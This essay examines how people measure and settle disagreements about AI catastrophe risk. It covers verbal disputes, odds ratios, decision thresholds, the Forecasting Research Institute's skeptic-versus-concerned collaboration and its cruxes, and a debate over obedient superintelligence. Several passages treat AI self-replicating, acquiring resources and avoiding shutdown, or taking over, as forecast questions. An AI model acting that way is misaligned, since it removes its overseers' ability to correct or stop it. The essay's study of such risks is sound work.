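Herd's remark that they "may be in agreement on the odds" in effect suggested that the dispute was merely verbal. Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the natural response to such a diagnosis is to declare the dispute over. A mistaken diagnosis can therefore end a discussion too early. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal, partly because philosophers tend to choose their words carefully. The burden is surely lighter for a forum thread that contains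 a loose paraphrase, but Herd could still have checked his guess by asking one question.

### Banning "trustworthy"

Chalmers suggests replacing a word like "trustworthy" with a numbered term for each meaning. Trustworthy₁ could mean having more empathy than sadism, which was Herd's standard. Trustworthy₂ could mean that other people can still remove the person from power, which is probably closer to the questioner's standard. Herd and the questioner would then each estimate the odds of AI ending up in trustworthy₁ hands and the odds of it ending up in trustworthy₂ hands.

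Suppose each had originally said that there was a 60% chance of trustworthy hands. These invented answers show what that could hide:

| Event | Herd | Questioner |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy₁: more empathy than sadism | **60%** | 85% |
| Trustworthy₂: others can still remove the holder | 30% | **60%** |

The bold figures are the ones the two people would have given at first, each using their own meaning. They disagree about both events, and the questioner is much more optimistic, even though those first figures match exactly. Chalmers calls this a merely verbal agreement. It is probably harder to notice than a verbal dispute, because people who think they agree rarely ask each other what they mean.

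The test can also leave people without the words to state their disagreement. Suppose Herd and the questioner both expect a generous president who rules for life, but Herd calls this a good outcome and the questioner calls it a terrible one. If we ban "good" and "terrible", they may argue about whether people ought to accept such a ruler. If we ban "ought" too, they may have no way to say what they disagree about.

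Chalmers doesn't conclude that such a dispute is verbal. He thinks a few concepts, perhaps including the moral "ought", are so basic that nobody can restate a dispute about them in simpler terms. He admits he has no conclusive argument against the view that no concept is more basic than the others. But even someone who holds that view can accept that Herd and the questioner might agree on every prediction and still disagree about morality.

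A dispute about the meaning of a word can have practical consequences. If a law licensed only "trustworthy" organizations to run the most capable AI, the definition of "trustworthy" would determine which organizations could run it.

### Percentage points and ratios of odds

Once two people have given numbers for the same event, the simplest measure of the gap is the difference in percentage points. The other common measure is the ratio of their odds:

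ratio of odds = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

Here p is the higher estimate and q the lower one.

| Estimates | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 9 | 11 |
| 45% and 54% | 9 | 1.4 |
| 90% and 99% | 9 | 11 |
| 10% and 80% | 70 | 36 |

The ratio between two people's odds equals the likelihood ratio of the evidence needed to move one person to the other's estimate. Evidence strong enough to move someone from 1% to 10% would move someone else from 45% to 90%. Much weaker evidence, perhaps a single persuasive article, might move someone from 45% to 54%.

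The ratio of the odds also stays the same if people estimate survival instead of catastrophe. A 10% chance of catastrophe is ten times a 1% chance, which sounds like a huge difference, but the matching chances of survival, 90% and 99%, sound almost equal. The odds differ by a factor of 11 either way.

The difference in percentage points measures what is at stake better than the ratio does. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a difference of nine points means 720 million expected deaths, whether the estimates are 1% and 10% or 45% and 54%. That makes the difference more useful for discussing how much to spend, although the ratio is still better for discussing evidence.

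Neither measure means much if the gap between two estimates is smaller than the uncertainty in them. Christiano said he might give 33% one day and 66% the next, a difference in odds of about a factor of four. Someone whose odds differ from his by a factor of 1.4 therefore can't be said to disagree with him. A factor of 11 would be harder to explain by day-to-day variation.

### When a gap changes a decision

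Two people can disagree about a probability and still want the same thing done. A precaution is worth its cost if

probability × harm it would prevent > cost

so each precaution has a threshold, its cost divided by the harm, above which it is worth taking. A gap between two estimates matters for a precaution only if the threshold lies between them.

Suppose that, given the harm a catastrophe would do, strict testing of AI models is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, a licensing system if it is above 5%, and a long pause in AI development if it is above 20%. (These thresholds are invented and assume that each measure removes the risk completely. If a measure removed only half the risk, its threshold would double.) People whose estimates are 1% and 10% will agree about testing and the pause, but disagree about licensing. People at 45% and 54% will agree about all three.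 People at 10% and 80% will disagree only about the pause, so they might campaign together for testing and licensing for years before noticing a practical difference.

The thresholds can differ between people too. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases will see more to lose from a pause than someone who expects better chatbots, and might oppose it at 30% while the other supports it at 15%. They would do better to discuss what would be lost in a pause than to argue about the probability.

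### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls it an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The project followed the institute's 2022 tournament, where four months of discussion, with incentives for good arguments, had barely changed the views of either the experts or the superforecasters (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

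The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Most came through recommendations from staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, or from the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, debated on a private forum and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other's views.

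Rosenberg and colleagues gave an unusually precise definition of the catastrophe. It meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

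The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The ratio of odds fell from about 330 to about 210, a reduction of only 8% on the log-odds scale. Little of this change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another of the six had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, and so may have been no less worried about AI than before.

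With a definition this strict, the groups may have been partly arguing about words. A disaster that killed nearly everyone but left two million survivors wouldn't have counted. So Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the probability that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The skeptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. That cuts the ratio of their odds to about 47, which is still enormous, so the definition explained some of the disagreement but most of it was real.

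The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, such as AI halving the population or making people very unhappy. The median was 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned, so their odds differed by a factor of only 1.6. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about timing. Both groups thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

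### The search for cruxes

A crux is a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030. They wanted questions whose answers would change estimates a lot on average, so an event that would shock everyone but almost certainly won't happen didn't qualify.

One of their examples is a woman called Alice who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Her current estimate has to be the average of the two:

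0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

This would have been one of the better cruxes for the concerned group, although neither answer would change Alice's mind dramatically.

The same rule limits how far a skeptic can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that it will later rise above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be more than 0.1%. So a skeptic looks stubborn in advance, even one who would respond sensibly to the evidence.

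In principle, the answer to a single question could settle almost all of a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%, but agree that it is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the transformation will happen, so by 2030 they will nearly agree about extinction as well. The study's participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for such questions, called cruxes, and gathered forecasts on the most promising, but found none that would come close to settling the disagreement this way.

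One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The median concerned participant gave such a finding a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. If it happened, the skeptics' median estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's.

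Several popular topics mattered very little. The median person in each group wouldn't have changed their estimate at all on learning whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030, or whether the government would require testing before AI models are released. People debating AI risk may be wasting their time arguing about these topics.

Each group's estimates were most sensitive to the opinions of people like its own members. If respected alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the skeptics' wouldn't change. If superforecasters became more worried, the skeptics' median would rise to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people expect their trusted peers to change their minds only in response to surprising new information. That's reasonable, but it means two groups with different trusted peers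 could keep disagreeing for a long time.

### Why they hardly moved

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement, because each group could summarize most of the other's arguments. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics' summary left out an important argument, which came first in the concerned group's own list. The concerned group thought extinction was likely because many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, whereas the skeptics thought it was unlikely because many things would have to go wrong.

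The two sides may disagree largely because they assume different outcomes happen by default. With five independent steps that each have a 50% chance of going wrong, the risk is about 3% if all five must go wrong to cause a bad outcome, but about 97% if all five must go right to prevent one. The two sides would have to agree on the default outcome before arguing about any single step.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the different defaults to different views of history. The skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, whereas the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in a real system.

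Another commenter thought the skeptics' unchanged views were strong evidence against the case for high risk. The commenter wrote that if a long argument can't persuade smart people with excellent forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the usual failure rate of long arguments about the future. The commenter also suspected that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, since being right would make them some of the most important people in history. The point about forecasting records is weaker than it seems, because most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions settled within two years.

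Perhaps nobody should expect more movement than this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of the scholars' answers about earlier collaborations described a change of belief. About 24% described no change, and about 41% were that it was complicated. People seldom gave up their theory, but they often understood better when it held.

According to a well-known argument, rational people shouldn't stay this far apart. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarizes the theorem behind it, by Robert Aumann. If two rational people start from the same prior beliefs, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on, their estimates must be equal. The skeptics and the concerned group plainly didn't start from the same beliefs, so the theorem doesn't show that either was irrational.

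The groups disagreed less about what to do than their estimates suggest. One skeptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, since both were "too damn high". This is right for precautions with little downside, but people with those two estimates would still disagree about a long pause that is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 20%.

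### Bets and scores

A bet can reveal a disagreement that people don't voice in polite conversation. Suppose a contract pays $100 if METR reports by 2030 that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown. A concerned participant who puts the probability at 25% values the contract at $25, and a skeptic who puts it at 1% values it at $1. If the skeptic sells it for $10, the buyer expects to gain $15 and the skeptic expects to gain $9. If two people refuse to trade at any price, they may disagree less than they thought, or they may dislike gambling or distrust each other.

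Agreeing on the terms of a bet is often more useful than the bet itself. To bet on "trustworthy hands", two people would first have to decide who will judge the result and by what standard. In doing so, they might discover that they don't disagree.

Scoring forecasts works in a similar way. Under the Brier score, people expect the best result if they report what they believe. Someone who believes 60% expects a score of 0.24 by saying 60% and a worse one, 0.28, by saying 80%. Writing the forecasts down beforehand is important because Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers on the adversarial collaboration, found that many experts later remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they had.

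Both methods work badly for extinction. A contract that pays $100 if everyone dies is worthless, even to someone who is sure that everyone will. Instead, the skeptic can give the worried person $100 now, to be repaid with a larger amount in ten years if humanity is still around. With interest at 4% a year, $100 would grow to $148. A skeptic who puts extinction within ten years at 1% would therefore want at least $150 back. Someone who puts it at 80% should be willing to promise up to $740, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. But someone at 10% should promise no more than $164, and the risk that the borrower won't repay could easily outweigh the difference.

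Scoring the forecasts has a different problem, which is that survival would barely distinguish them. The skeptics' final median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. If humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe, the skeptics will have given that outcome a 99.88% chance and the concerned group 80%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 in the skeptics' favor. A catastrophe would favor the concerned group by about 167 to 1, but there might be nobody left to score the forecasts.

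Researchers therefore score forecasts of nearer events and hope that accuracy on those indicates accuracy on distant ones. So far, the results haven't shown which side is more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

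This weakens the argument for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates because of their better records. It doesn't support the experts' higher estimates either, since the tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and someone who forecasts the next three years well may not do so for the next 75. More questions will be settled in 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the results should show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about existential risk.

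The institute has also begun asking its LEAP panel old questions again, starting with one from the summer of 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Repeated answers can show whether the groups are moving closer together, even before anyone knows which is right.

### Where Herd and cousin_it disagreed

After his 2026 debate with cousin_it about obedient superintelligence, Herd wrote that he had realized while exchanging drafts that they were "making separate points more than disagreeing". cousin_it argued that nobody should put an elite in charge of such AI, because the elite would mistreat everyone else. Herd argued that nobody should give everyone an AI capable of taking over the world, because that would be even riskier. A person can accept both arguments, and Herd opposed both options. Both writers would prefer not to build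 superintelligence, or to build one with good values of its own.

He wasn't sure they disagreed about how powerful AI should become before someone restricts public access to it. But he said they still disagreed about his central point, how risky it would be for one person to control an obedient superintelligence. They would disagree even without the word "risky", because they had very different expectations of how such a person would treat everyone else. cousin_it never gave a probability, so we can't measure how far apart their estimates are.

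They also disagreed about which of the two bad options to choose if those were the only ones. Herd preferred few owners, and cousin_it preferred many. So "separate points" is a better description of how they argued than of what they concluded.

One reader suggested that the crux between cousin_it and Herd was whether they supported any kind of wealth tax. The reader predicted that cousin_it would and, less confidently, that Herd wouldn't, or would want one too small to matter. Herd replied that he very much endorsed a wealth tax during the transition to advanced AI. The proposed crux failed because agreeing on a wealth tax did nothing to resolve their main dispute.

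The exchange led Herd and cousin_it to a better crux, Herd's expectation that superintelligence will produce so much that even a selfish ruler's leftovers will be enormous. But it is mainly a crux for Herd, because abundance wouldn't remove cousin_it's worry that the ruler might replace us with creatures he liked better.

### The original exchange, restated

Herd and the questioner could have avoided most of the confusion about "good" and "decent" by agreeing on what they were estimating. Suppose both assume that the United States has raced to build AGI, built it first and made it follow instructions. They each estimate the probabilities of two separate events within 20 years of the AGI starting work. The reasons in the table come from what they wrote in 2024, but **all the figures are invented for illustration**.

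| | Herd | Questioner |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls the AGI has more empathy than sadism throughout the 20 years | 60–80% | 40–60% |
| Voters or courts can still remove whoever controls it when the 20 years end | 20–40% | 20–40% |
| Main reason | Helping people would cost the holder almost nothing, so slight goodwill is enough | The West did well with divided power, and voters still choose selfish, power-hungry leaders |

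On these figures, the questioner and Herd agree about accountability but disagree about character, where the middles of their ranges are 70% and 50% and the odds differ by a factor of 2.3. The ranges meet at 60%, so a little evidence could bring them into agreement. The questioner might ask why voters who so often choose selfish leaders would rarely choose a cruel one, and Herd might ask how many selfish leaders would refuse to help people if they lost nothing by it.
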